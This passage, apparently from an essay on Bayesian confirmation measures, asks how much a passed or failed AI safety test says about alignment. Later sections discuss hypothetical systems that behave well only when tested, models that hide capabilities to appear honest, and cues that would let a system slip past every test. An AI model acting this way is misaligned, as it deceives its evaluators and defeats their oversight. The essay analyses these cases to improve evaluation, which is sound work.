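Even a single reader can find that the measures disagree about which of two tests gave stronger evidence. Suppose the prior is 50% and evaluators can use either of two test suites. Suite 1 is very harsh. Aligned systems pass it 20% of the time and misaligned ones 1% of the time. Aligned systems always pass suite 2, and misaligned ones pass it 20% of the time. These are the expected results for 1,000 systems, half of them aligned:

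| | Aligned, pass | Misaligned, pass | Aligned, fail | Misaligned, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite 1 | 100 | 5 | 400 | 495 |
| Suite 2 | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |

A pass on suite 1 raises the probability of alignment to 95%, and a pass on suite 2 raises it to 83%.

| Measure | Pass on suite 1 | Pass on suite 2 | Stronger pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.45 | 0.33 | Suite 1 |
| r | 1.90 | 1.67 | Suite 1 |
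| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 5 | Suite 1 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.67 | Suite 1 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.67 | Suite 1 |
| s | 0.51 | 0.83 | Suite 2 |
| n | 0.19 | 0.80 | Suite 2 |
| m | 0.10 | 0.40 | Suite 2 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.20 | Suite 2 |

The measures d, r, l, Z and F give a higher score to a test that passes fewer misaligned systems for each aligned system it passes. On suite 1, 5 of the 105 systems that pass are misaligned, compared with 100 of 600 on suite 2. Suite 1 also fails 400 aligned systems, but this makes no difference to its score on these measures.

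The measures n, m and c are higher for a test that sorts the whole group well. If a company released every system that passed and held back every system that failed, it would make the right decision for 595 of the 1,000 systems with suite 1 and for 900 with suite 2. With a prior of 50%, the number of right decisions is always 500 × (1 + n). Christensen's s is higher when the share of aligned systems differs more between those that pass and those that fail. On suite 1, 95% of the systems that pass are aligned, compared with 45% of those that fail. On suite 2, the figures are 83% and zero.

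As with the stricter test earlier, the 400 aligned systems that fail suite 1 matter to a company choosing a suite, but not to someone judging a system that has already passed. Roche makes a similar distinction, saying that s, n, m and c don't measure the size of an increase in probability and are best understood through a different conception of confirmation.

How s ranks the suites also depends on the reader's prior. For someone with a prior of 1%, a pass on suite 1 raises the probability of alignment to 17% and a failure lowers it to 0.8%, so s is 0.16. A pass on suite 2 raises it to only 4.8% and a failure lowers it to zero, so s is 0.05. Suite 1 has the higher s for anyone with a prior below about 27%. Each of the other eight measures ranks the two suites in the same order whatever the prior. A pass on suite 1 always gives the higher posterior because its likelihood ratio is higher, and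 n, m and c rank the suites by the gap between the pass rates, which doesn't depend on the prior.

### When is a likelihood ratio "strong"?

Statisticians have tried to give phrases like "strong evidence" a fixed meaning by assigning them to ranges of the likelihood ratio. Harold Jeffreys proposed the best-known scale. Kass and Raftery merged two of its categories and also proposed a scale of their own.

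| Jeffreys, simplified | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2: not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3: not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10: substantial | 3 to 20: positive |
| 10 to 100: strong | 20 to 150: strong |
| Over 100: decisive | Over 150: very strong |

Suppose aligned systems pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 6% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 15, which is "strong" on Jeffreys's scale but only "positive" on Kass and Raftery's. A ratio of 120 is "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale and "strong" on Kass and Raftery's.

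StatLect's *Jeffreys scale* gives a later version in which ratios from 3 to 10 are "moderate", those from 30 to 100 are "very strong" and those above 100 are "extreme". A pass on suite 2, with a ratio of 5, is therefore "substantial", "positive" or "moderate" evidence, depending on the scale. People also use the words without any scale. The *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* describes a drug test that is positive for 95% of heroin users and 10% of other people, and calls a positive result "strong incremental evidence" of heroin use, although the ratio of 9.5 is below "strong" on all three scales.

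The boundaries are mostly round numbers on a logarithmic scale. Jeffreys used steps of one half in the base-10 logarithm, which is why one boundary is 3.2, the square root of 10. Kass and Raftery doubled the natural logarithm, to match the scale of some familiar statistical tests, and put their boundaries at 2, 6 and 10, which correspond to ratios of about 3, 20 and 150. They found their own categories suitable in their experience, and described Jeffreys's categories as a rough statement about standards of evidence in science. *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* argues that l is the only measure on which gaps between scores could have a fixed meaning, but even if this is right, it doesn't determine where "strong" should begin.

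Kass and Raftery add that the right standard may depend on the context. They cite Evett's argument that forensic evidence alone should count as conclusive in a criminal trial only if it leaves the odds of guilt at 1,000 to 1 or more. This threshold applies to the final odds, so the likelihood ratio needed to reach it depends on the prior. If people wanted odds of 1,000 to 1 that a system is aligned, someone who started at 50% would need a ratio of 1,000, the skeptic at 1% would need 99,000, and the optimist at 99% only about 10.

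### Why no cut-off on l matches one on d, r or Z

If support is measured by d, r or Z, the likelihood ratio that a pass needs to reach a given threshold also depends on the prior. Suppose one person calls a pass strong if it raises the probability of alignment by at least 20 percentage points (d ≥ 0.2), another if it at least doubles that probability (r ≥ 2), and a third if it removes at least half of the doubt (Z ≥ 0.5). The table gives the likelihood ratio needed to reach each threshold.

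| Prior | d of at least 0.2 | r of at least 2 | Z of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 2.02 | 101 |
| 24% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 2.3 | Infinite | 3 |
| 90% | Impossible | Impossible | 2.1 |
| 99% | Impossible | Impossible | 2.01 |

Some entries are impossible because a hypothesis with prior probability p can score at most 1 − p on d and 1/p on r. Crupi and colleagues call this maximum the hypothesis's confirmability. A probability of 90% cannot rise by 20 percentage points, nor can it double. Doubling a probability of 50% requires proof, because the result is 100%.

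Choosing different cut-offs can't solve the problem. For any finite likelihood ratio, r approaches 1 as the prior approaches 100%, Z approaches 0 as the prior approaches 0, and the difference measure d approaches 0 at both extremes. Even a likelihood ratio of a million gives an r of only 1.01 for someone who started at 99%. So a pass that counts as strong on l will always fall below a given cut-off on d, r or Z for some priors.

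The cut-offs can be connected by specifying a range of priors. A pass with a likelihood ratio of 6.4 raises the probability of alignment by at least 20 percentage points for anyone whose prior is between 5% and 75%, and at least doubles it for anyone whose prior is 40% or lower. A pass needs a ratio of 11 to at least halve the probability of misalignment for everyone whose prior for alignment is 10% or higher.

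## Does one failure always count for more than a pass?

A single true counterexample refutes a universal claim, which no number of favorable cases can prove. If a system acts on a harmful aim of its own even once, it is not aligned, however many tests it passed before. A failed test may be stronger evidence than a passed one on some measures of support and not on others, though people often conclude from this asymmetry that it must be stronger.

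A pass is a search for misalignment that found nothing. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that finding nothing is evidence of absence if somebody really looked and the evidence was more likely to turn up if the thing was there. This contradicts the popular motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. For example, if you look for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and find none, that is some evidence that no bear has visited. Stephens adds that this argument establishes only the direction of the support, not the amount.

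### When a failure refutes alignment

Suppose again that aligned systems always pass a test, misaligned ones pass 10% of the time, and a reader's prior probability of alignment is 24%. Of 1,000 systems, all 240 aligned ones pass, as do 76 of the 760 misaligned ones. A pass therefore raises that probability to 76%. The 684 systems that fail are all misaligned, so a failure lowers it to zero. The table uses natural logarithms for r and l.

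| Measure | Pass | Failure | Larger in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of r | 1.15 | −∞ | Failure |
| l | 2.30 | −∞ | Failure |
| F | 0.82 | −1 | Failure |
| Z | 0.68 | −1 | Failure |
| d | 0.52 | −0.24 | Pass |
| s | 0.76 | −0.76 | Equal |
| n | 0.90 | −0.90 | Equal |
| m | 0.68 | −0.68 | Equal |
| c | 0.16 | −0.16 | Equal |

In the first four rows, the refutation gets the lowest possible score. But on d, it scores −p, because it can remove only the probability p that the reader started with. A pass therefore outweighs a refutation on d whenever it more than doubles the probability of alignment. On this test, this happens for every reader with a prior below 44%. For a reader with a prior of 1%, the pass scores 0.08 and the refutation −0.01.

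This is because the prior is always the weighted average of the two possible posteriors. The 316 systems that pass gain 52 percentage points each, the 684 that fail lose 24 each, and the total gain equals the total loss. So on d, the less likely result always counts for more. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other. This is correct if strength means percentage points, but it can be wrong on l, as a noisier test will show.

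The result for r depends on its scale. Crupi and colleagues subtract 1 from r instead of taking its logarithm, which leaves the order of all cases unchanged. The pass then scores 2.2 and the refutation −1, so the pass now has the larger magnitude. An ordering of cases is therefore not enough to compare the size of a positive score with that of a negative one.

We can avoid this problem by asking whether a pass supports "the system is aligned" more than a failure supports "the system is misaligned", since both scores are then positive. For most measures, the answer is the same as in the table. But on r, the pass multiplies the probability of alignment by 3.2, while the failure multiplies the probability of misalignment by only 1.3, so the pass is stronger on any scale. The pass is also stronger on m, at 0.68 against 0.22.

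### When aligned systems sometimes fail

In practice, a failure is a reported counterexample, and the report can be wrong. The discussion so far has assumed that it is correct. Hájek and Joyce trace the general difficulty to Pierre Duhem, who recognized in 1905 that scientists test a hypothesis together with other assumptions that may be false. When a prediction fails, the probability of the hypothesis, an assumption, or both can fall.

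Suppose half of all systems are aligned, and there is a 10% chance that the grader is broken and fails everything. When the grader works, aligned systems always pass and misaligned ones pass 20% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability of alignment from 50% to 11%, and the probability that the grader works from 90% to 78%. The failure refutes only the combined claim that the system is aligned and the grader works.

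The infinite scores disappear if aligned systems can fail. A failure divides the odds of alignment by (1 − b)/(1 − a), which is at most 1/(1 − a). So if a test wrongly fails 1 in 100 aligned systems, a failure divides the odds by at most 100. Similarly, a pass multiplies the odds by at most 1/b.

On l, a failure outweighs a pass when it divides the odds by more than a pass multiplies them:

(1 − b) / (1 − a) > a / b

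Multiplying both sides by b(1 − a) gives:

b(1 − b) > a(1 − a)

The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half and falls equally on either side, so a failure outweighs a pass only if b is closer to one half than a is. Since a is greater than b, this happens when b is greater than 1 − a, that is, when misaligned systems pass more often than aligned systems fail. The same condition holds for F.

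A failure does not always count for more than a pass. If aligned systems pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned systems pass it 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is aligned by 4.5 and a failure divides them by 8, so the failure counts for more. But if aligned systems pass only 60% of the time, because the grader often mistakes innocent errors for sabotage, and misaligned systems pass 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 12 and a failure divides them by only about 2.4.

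On l, the pass on this noisy test counts for more whatever the reader's prior, but on d and Z the answer depends on the prior:

| Prior | d, pass | d, failure | Z, pass | Z, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.35 | −0.57 |
| 50% | 0.42 | −0.20 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.91 | −0.12 |

A failure counts for more than a pass on d only for the optimist in the last row, and on Z only for the skeptic in the first row. The optimist gives the system a 55% chance of passing, so a pass is the more likely result. On l it is also the stronger evidence, contrary to the rule about expected evidence.

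A long series of tests can easily become noisy in this way. The imaginary coding assistant described earlier takes 1,000 tests and, if misaligned, sabotages 1% of its tasks. If the grader also mistakenly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks, an aligned assistant gets no flags 37% of the time, and a misaligned one 0.0016% of the time. If a single flag counts as a failure, a clean run multiplies the odds of alignment by about 23,000, but a failure divides them by only 1.6.

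The failure is such weak evidence partly because the word "fail" leaves out how many flags there were. An aligned assistant would get one flag on average and a misaligned one about 11, so a report of 11 flags would be strong evidence of misalignment. Evaluators can also examine the flagged work. If they establish that even one flagged piece of work was deliberate sabotage in pursuit of the system's own aims, they have a true counterexample.

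### Should the two results be equally strong?

Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, try to narrow the choice of measures by asking which pairs of scores should be equal in size. Their condition of evidence symmetry requires E to support H as strongly as not-E counts against H. On a measure that satisfies this condition, a pass and a failure are always equally strong evidence.

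One of the two examples used to reject evidence symmetry involves researchers who have examined thousands of objects and are almost certain that all ravens are black. They would learn very little from another object that is not a non-black raven, but a non-black raven would refute the hypothesis. Similarly, one more pass adds little evidence about a system that has already passed many tests.

In the other example, someone draws a card at random. Learning that it is the seven of spades proves that it is black, while learning that it is not the seven of spades lowers the probability of black only from 50% to 49%. The confirming result is much stronger in this case. So Eells and Fitelson's argument shows that the two results can differ in strength, but not that failures generally count for more. If only aligned systems could pass a test, and most of them failed it, a pass would likewise be much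 stronger evidence than a failure.

Eells and Fitelson add that the examples don't depend on proof or refutation, since reports from reliable but fallible assistants would show the same pattern. Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time about whether the card is the seven of spades. A "yes" from the assistant raises the probability that the card is black from 50% to 83%, while a "no" lowers it only to 49%.

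They also reject commutativity, which requires E to support H as strongly as H supports E. Learning that a card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is black only raises the probability that it is the seven of spades from 1/52 to 1/26. The support is equal in both directions on r, because both probabilities double.

They accept hypothesis symmetry, which requires E to support H exactly as strongly as it counts against not-H. They reason that there is "only so much credence to pass around", so whatever one hypothesis gains, its negation must lose. They don't claim to have proved this, but they couldn't think of a counterexample.

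A defender of r can reply that support depends on proportional change, and that the gain and the loss are equal only in percentage points. But then the strength of a result depends on whether we describe it as evidence against alignment or as evidence for misalignment. The refutation in the first table has a log r of −∞ under the first description and only 0.27 under the second, although both describe the same fact.

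| Measure | Evidence symmetry | Hypothesis symmetry | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | No | Yes | No |
| l, F | No | Yes | No |
| Z | No | Yes | Only for disconfirming evidence |
| Logarithm of r | No | No | Yes |
| s, n | Yes | Yes | No |
| m | Yes | No | No |
| c | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the measures that Eells and Fitelson consider, only d, l and their equivalents have the pattern they want, "no, yes, no". They did not consider Z. Crupi and colleagues defend Z's mixed result on commutativity by pointing out that Eells and Fitelson's counterexamples all involve confirming evidence. For disconfirming evidence, they describe two devices that are each right 95% of the time, one detecting aces and the other face cards. Since no ace is a face card, they think a report of an ace should count as much against a face card as a report of a face card counts against an ace, and on Z it does.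 On the likelihood ratio, one report divides the odds by 2.2 and the other by 2.0. This gap is small, so the example is only a weak reason to prefer Z to l.

### What defenders of s and d can answer

The s score of a test equals the d score of a pass minus the d score of a failure, here 0.52 − (−0.24) = 0.76. Since each test has only one such number, defenders of s can say that it was never meant to compare a pass with a failure. Hájek and Joyce call what s measures probative evidence. In their example, one clinician is almost certain that a patient has strep throat and another doubts it. They can still agree that a positive test would leave the diagnosis well supported and a negative one would leave it poorly supported. But they won't always agree. If the test is right 95% of the time and the first clinician starts out 95% sure of strep, a negative result leaves that clinician 50% sure.

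Stretching the negative half of s's scale would make failures count for more without changing the order of any cases, but it wouldn't remove the problem. A pass would still support "aligned" exactly as strongly as a failure supports "misaligned". In the raven example, the observation from which the researchers learned almost nothing would still support their hypothesis as strongly as a white raven would support its negation.

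A better defense of d is that a refutation can matter less to a decision than a pass does. Suppose again that releasing an aligned system brings in $100 million and releasing a misaligned one costs $100 million. If the prior probability that the system is aligned is 24%, releasing it has an expected loss of $52 million, so the company shouldn't release it. A failure strengthens the case against release but doesn't change the decision. A pass turns the expected loss into an expected gain of $52 million, so the company should then release the system.

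However, a refutation is final, which its small score on d does not show. If the system passes first and then fails, its probability of alignment goes from 24% to 76% and then to zero. The same refutation would score −0.24 on d before the pass and −0.76 after it, but in both cases no later pass could raise the probability above zero. The infinite score on l reflects this, because no finite number of passes can offset it.

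Only a true counterexample is final, and this is the part of the asymmetry that comes from logic. A pass isn't final as long as some misaligned system could pass, and neither is a failure that might be a mistake. If aligned systems pass a test 90% of the time and misaligned systems pass it 20% of the time, one failure divides the odds of alignment by 8, but two independent passes multiply them by about 20, so the odds end up about 2.5 times as high as before the three tests. Whether such a failure counts for more than one pass depends on the measure, the test's error rates and, for some measures, the reader's prior.

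## What does a pass say against a system that behaves well only when tested?

A system with test-conditional misalignment behaves well when tested and acts on harmful aims at other times. It passes every test that an aligned system passes, so a pass can't be evidence against this kind of misalignment. A pass even raises the probability that the system is misaligned in this way, for a reason philosophers studied long before AI testing.

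### Adding an irrelevant claim

The problem of irrelevant conjunction first arose for an older theory of confirmation, on which evidence confirms a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis entails the evidence. If "the system is aligned" entails that the system will pass, then so does "the system is aligned and it will rain tomorrow". On this theory, a pass therefore confirms the combined claim, and would do so whatever claim replaced the one about rain.

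The problem survives in Bayesian theory. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, call a claim X irrelevant when adding it to H makes no difference to the probability of the evidence:

P(E | H and X) = P(E | H)

They prove that if E confirms H, it also confirms "H and X". Adding X changes neither the probability of E given the hypothesis nor P(E), so r stays the same and is still above 1. The difference measure d equals the prior multiplied by r − 1, so it shrinks in proportion to the prior:

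d(H and X) = P(X | H) × d(H)

This is exactly the proportion Rosenkrantz wanted, and it holds even when H makes the evidence probable but not certain. The likelihood ratio also falls, though not in proportion.

In the earlier test, aligned systems pass 90% of the time and misaligned ones 20% of the time, and the prior is 30%. Let X be "it will rain tomorrow", with a probability of 50%.

| Measure | Pass, H | Pass, H and rain | Failure, H | Failure, H and rain |
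|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| r | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.21 | −0.83 | −0.83 |

Hawthorne and Fitelson offer the lower scores on d and l as the Bayesian solution. The evidence supports "aligned and rain", but less than it supports "aligned" alone.

The columns for a failure show another problem, which Crupi and Tentori (2010) first pointed out in *Irrelevant Conjunction*. On d and l, adding the claim about rain makes a failure count for less. Crupi and Tentori imagine a Dr. Cheap, who learns that new evidence disconfirms his hypothesis and weakens the disconfirmation by adding one irrelevant claim after another. They prove that each of eight well-known measures has one of two faults. Either adding an irrelevant claim does not lower confirmation when the evidence is favorable, as on r and m, or it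 weakens disconfirmation when the evidence is unfavorable. Z has neither fault.

A defender of l can reply that adding an irrelevant claim X to H weakens both confirmation and disconfirmation. Crupi and Tentori answer that this can't be true of refutations. Evidence that refutes H also refutes "H and X", and by Logicality both hypotheses must get the lowest possible score. But a defender of l can make an exception for refutations, so this is only a modest point in favor of Z.

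Some philosophers see no fault in r here. Pitts, in *Irrelevant conjunction and the ratio measure or historical skepticism*, considers the claim that all swans are white and all lions are brave. White swans give no support to the part about lions. Pitts argues that the whole claim should therefore get exactly as much support as the part about swans, as it does on r.

### Three hypotheses and one pass

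Alignment and test-conditional misalignment both imply that the system behaves well whenever anyone tests it. Alignment adds that it also behaves well the rest of the time, and test-conditional misalignment adds that it doesn't. Neither addition affects the chance of a pass, so both are irrelevant in Hawthorne and Fitelson's sense. A pass confirms the shared claim, so it raises the probability of both hypotheses.

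Suppose that of 1,000 systems, 600 are aligned, 100 have test-conditional misalignment, and 300 are openly misaligned and sure to fail. The first two groups all pass, making 700 passes. A pass therefore raises the probability that a system is aligned from 60% to 86% (600 in 700), and the probability that it has test-conditional misalignment from 10% to 14% (100 in 700).

| Measure | Support for alignment | Support for test-conditional misalignment |
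|---|---|---|
| d | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| r | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.5 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| s | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| n | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| m | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.18 | 0.03 |

All nine measures are above their neutral values in both columns, so the pass confirms both hypotheses whichever measure someone prefers.

The two scores on r are equal because both hypotheses entail the evidence. The probability of E given any such hypothesis, however improbable the hypothesis, is 1, so r is 1/P(E). Here it is 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

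Alignment scores six times as high as test-conditional misalignment on d because it was six times as probable before the test. The pass leaves that ratio of probabilities unchanged. If 100 systems were aligned and 600 had test-conditional misalignment, the two scores on d would be swapped, even though the test and its result would be the same. The gaps between the two hypotheses' scores on l and on Z also come from the priors.

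Suppose instead that someone already knows the system isn't openly misaligned. Only the other two hypotheses remain, and a pass is certain on both, so it can't help this person tell them apart on any measure. The likelihood ratio between them and r are both 1, and d, Z, F, n, m and c are all 0. Christensen's s is undefined, because it requires the probability of alignment after a failure, and no failure is possible.

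Unlike l, r can be used to compare two hypotheses directly. Dividing one hypothesis's r score by another's gives their likelihood ratio, because P(E) cancels out. Equal r scores therefore mean the evidence doesn't favor either hypothesis over the other. An l score compares a hypothesis with all its alternatives combined, so l scores of 4 for alignment and 1.5 for test-conditional misalignment don't mean the pass favored alignment over test-conditional misalignment.

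The comparison gets worse for alignment if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose that aligned systems pass only 90% of the time, while systems with test-conditional misalignment are careful enough to always pass. Then 540 aligned systems and all 100 systems with test-conditional misalignment pass, so the odds of alignment against test-conditional misalignment fall from 6 to 1 to 5.4 to 1. A pass still raises the probability of alignment from 60% to 84%, because it rules out the openly misaligned systems.

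### Can good behavior be evidence of deception?

In this example, a pass lowers the total probability of misalignment from 40% to 14% but raises the probability of the kind that appears only outside tests. People who discuss deceptive AI can easily confuse these two changes.

*Smoke without fire is scary* (Jermyn, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. He proposed that finding the precursors of deception in a model, such as self-awareness, but suspiciously finding no deception, is itself evidence of deception. A commenter called localdeity objected, much as Dawes did to the psychiatrist, that seeing deception and not seeing it can't both be evidence of deception.

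Another commenter, Ben, replied that a model could be honest, partly effective at deception or very adept at it. Seeing no signs of deception rules out the partly effective deceiver, which can raise the probability of both other options. A third commenter, TurnTrout, said this didn't answer the objection, and asked for any set of priors under which the same hypothesis becomes more probable both when evaluators see deception and when they don't.

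No such priors exist, so TurnTrout and localdeity are right. But Ben is also right that one result can make two hypotheses more probable at once. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model is not deceptive, a 30% chance that it is deceptive in ways the test would detect, and a 10% chance that it is adept enough at deception to show no signs. If evaluators find no signs of deception, these probabilities become 86%, 0% and 14%. The probability that the model is deceptive at all falls from 40% to 14%, while the probability that it is very adept at deception rises from 10% to 14%. If evaluators had seen signs of deception, the probability of a very adept deceiver would have fallen to zero.

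Jermyn's main case differs from an ordinary passed test because a reassuring result could be evidence of deception. A company measures the capabilities that deception requires, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, and finds that its largest models score lower than its middle-sized ones. Capabilities rarely get worse as models grow, so Jermyn thinks the natural explanation is that the largest models are hiding them. Suppose an honest large model has a 5% chance of scoring this low, and a deceptive one has a 50% chance. A low score then divides the odds of honesty by 10. A high score multiplies those odds by 1.9, so to be consistent, the company must also count a high score in favor of honesty.

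### The average hidden in b

The likelihood ratio for alignment was 4 because b, averaged over the two kinds of misalignment, was 25%:

b = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

Readers who assume different mixtures of misaligned systems get different ratios. The same pass has a ratio of 100 for someone who thinks test-conditional systems make up 1% of misaligned ones, and 1.1 for someone who thinks they make up 90%. So although l doesn't depend on the prior for alignment, it depends on the priors for the kinds of misalignment, and people may disagree about those even more.

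In *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, Titelbaum (2022) uses general relativity to illustrate the difficulty that Mayo raised. It is hard to say how probable a result would be if the theory were false.

The statistician G. A. Barnard raised this difficulty with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a 1962 discussion that *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints. Savage held that people can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". Barnard replied that nobody knows the probability of heads if "something else" is true. Savage admitted that such probabilities are vague, but thought the method workable as long as "something else" is rather improbable.

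That condition may be reasonable for the melting point of a metal, which was roughly Savage's example, but it is much less reasonable for a safety test, where "something else" is every form of misalignment, including forms nobody has thought of. Evaluators run the test because they don't know how probable misalignment is.

Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, measure evidence without choosing any shares. They divide the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. They use this measure when there are more than two hypotheses, because the log-likelihood ratio works without priors only when there are exactly two and each gives the evidence a definite probability.

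In the example, the pass has a probability of 1 under alignment, 1 under test-conditional misalignment and 0 under open misalignment, so the three hypotheses get weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The weights contain no priors, and they correctly show a tie between the two hypotheses that predicted the pass. But they depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we split test-conditional misalignment into systems that recognize tests by their wording and systems that recognize them by their date, the weight of alignment falls to 1/3, even though the test and the system are the same.

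Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, defend the e-value as a measure of evidence that offers another way to handle hypotheses covering many possibilities and combines naturally across studies. To use it, evaluators assign a score to each possible result in advance. The scores can't be negative, and their average must be no more than 1 under every version of the hypothesis that the evaluators hope to reject. A result that scores well above 1 is evidence against all the versions together.

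A system with test-conditional misalignment always passes, so its average score is the score for a pass. The rule therefore caps that score at 1, which is neutral. The e-value doesn't require evaluators to choose shares, but a pass then provides no evidence against misalignment unless they leave the test-conditional kind out of the hypothesis.

### Comparing alignment with one rival at a time

Royall and Sober would avoid the problem by not asking how a pass bears on "misaligned somehow". They are likelihoodists, who hold that evidence can only favor one specific hypothesis over another. Titelbaum explains that their central principle is the law of likelihood, in a form that the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965. In this form, the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under two hypotheses measures how strongly the evidence favors one over the other.

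A likelihoodist could report three likelihood ratios from the example, none of which depends on anyone's priors. The pass refutes open misalignment, so it favors both alignment and test-conditional misalignment over open misalignment by an infinite ratio. The ratio between alignment and test-conditional misalignment is 1.

The approach can seem to give too much credit to contrived hypotheses. In an example of Royall's, someone shuffles a deck and draws the ace of diamonds. The probability of drawing this card is 1/52 with an ordinary deck and 1 with a trick deck containing only aces of diamonds. The draw therefore favors the trick deck by 52 to 1. Royall replies that how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over another is a separate question from what to believe. Most people would still believe the deck was ordinary, because such trick decks are rare.

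Like the trick deck, the hypothesis that a system behaves well only when tested fits the result perfectly. The pass can't answer the objection that this hypothesis is far-fetched, because that objection concerns its prior probability. Answering it requires evidence about how training shapes systems.

Titelbaum offers a counterexample to the law of likelihood from the card game Hearts. A player who receives the two of hearts will be mildly annoyed. Any other heart, or the queen of spades, will make him angry. You glimpse the card and see only that it is a heart. The probability of a heart is 1 if he is mildly annoyed and 12/13 if he is angry, so by the law the evidence favors mild annoyance. Titelbaum thinks the evidence clearly favors anger. The Bayesian measure l gives the same result, because the likelihood ratio is 36 for anger and 4.25 for mild annoyance.

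A likelihoodist can rightly reply that the glimpse lowered the odds of anger against mild annoyance from 13:1 to 12:1, a slight shift towards mild annoyance, as the law implies. Anger scores higher on l because l compares each mood with all its alternatives, including the 38 harmless cards that the glimpse ruled out. Alignment scored higher than test-conditional misalignment for the same reason, although the odds between them did not change.

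Sober, by contrast, accepts the Bayesian answer when priors rest on data, as they do with a deck of cards, and treats likelihoodism as a fallback for when they don't. Titelbaum compares likelihoodism used this way to a magazine that is wrong about the one subject you know well, which gives you little reason to trust it about the rest. The comparison is unfair if the Law of Likelihood was never wrong about the odds between the two moods.

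But Titelbaum is right that likelihoods alone don't settle how well the evidence supports a single hypothesis. Barnard, who favored likelihoods, admitted that people can use them to set odds on one hypothesis against another, but not against "the rest of the universe". Someone deciding whether to release a system wants to know whether it is aligned, and that requires a weight for each rival hypothesis. Likelihoodists can keep those weights out of the evaluator's report, but the decision-maker must still supply them.

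### What finite tests cannot identify

The likelihood ratio of 1 between alignment and test-conditional misalignment doesn't depend on using a weak test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general result as a theorem with three assumptions:

1. Evaluators observe the system's behavior in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible systems include some whose behavior can depend on signs that they are in a test.
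3. At least two different hypotheses about the system lead to the same behavior in all the tested situations and to different behavior elsewhere.

No behavioral test limited to those situations can therefore show which of the two hypotheses is true. Any set of results has the same probability under both, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, and repeating the tests wouldn't change this.

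The theorem applies whether or not the system intends to deceive. A system might behave well in tests only because they share some feature, such as a style of question, that real use lacks. Santos-Grueiro separates this fragility from strategic behavior, but the two look the same during the tests.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which comes close to stating it. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional limit and not a universal impossibility. Like the proof in *The Alignment Trap*, it does not establish how probable the troublesome hypotheses are. If training almost never produced misaligned systems that behave well only when tested, the theorem would still be true, and a pass could still be strong evidence of alignment.

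Santos-Grueiro also proves that the less information a system has about whether it is in a test, the less its behavior can differ between tests and real use. Suppose the only available cue is right 55% of the time in both settings. It then indicates "test" in 55% of tests and 45% of real situations, so the probability of any given action can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two.

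A system that misbehaved whenever this cue indicated real use would misbehave in 45% of tests, so it couldn't keep a clean record for long. A one-sided cue is more dangerous. Suppose 2% of real situations contain a sign that never appears in tests. A system that misbehaves only when it sees that sign passes every test, even though its rates of misbehavior in tests and real use differ by only 2 percentage points. Making tests more realistic on average therefore doesn't guarantee that they will catch such a system.

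### More passes and their ceiling

Most evaluations include many tests. If the results were independent among aligned systems and among misaligned ones, ten passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 each would have a combined ratio of about 110.

Independence among misaligned systems fails when there are several kinds of them. Let e be the share of the misalignment probability that belongs to systems that pass everything, and suppose it is 25%. The other misaligned systems have a 50% chance of passing each test, independently, and aligned systems always pass. The chance that a misaligned system passes n tests is then:

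b = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

| Number of passes | b for the whole series | Likelihood ratio of the series | Ratio if passes were independent | Ratio added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.251 | 4.0 | 110 | 1.003 |

The tenth test is as likely as the first to catch a misaligned system that testing can detect, but it adds almost nothing because hardly any of those systems are left by then. After one pass, systems that pass every test account for 40% of the remaining probability of misalignment. That share rises to 73% after three passes and 99.7% after ten.

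The total likelihood ratio can never exceed 4, because misaligned systems pass the whole series at least 25% of the time and aligned systems can't pass it more than 100% of the time. In general, the likelihood ratio of any number of passes is at most 1/e. This limits the other measures too. The table gives the highest values that any series of passes can reach for someone who starts out 60% sure that the system is aligned.

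| e | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | d | r | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 75% | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 4 | 86% | 0.26 | 1.43 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 10 | 94% | 0.34 | 1.56 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 100 | 99.3% | 0.39 | 1.66 | 0.98 |

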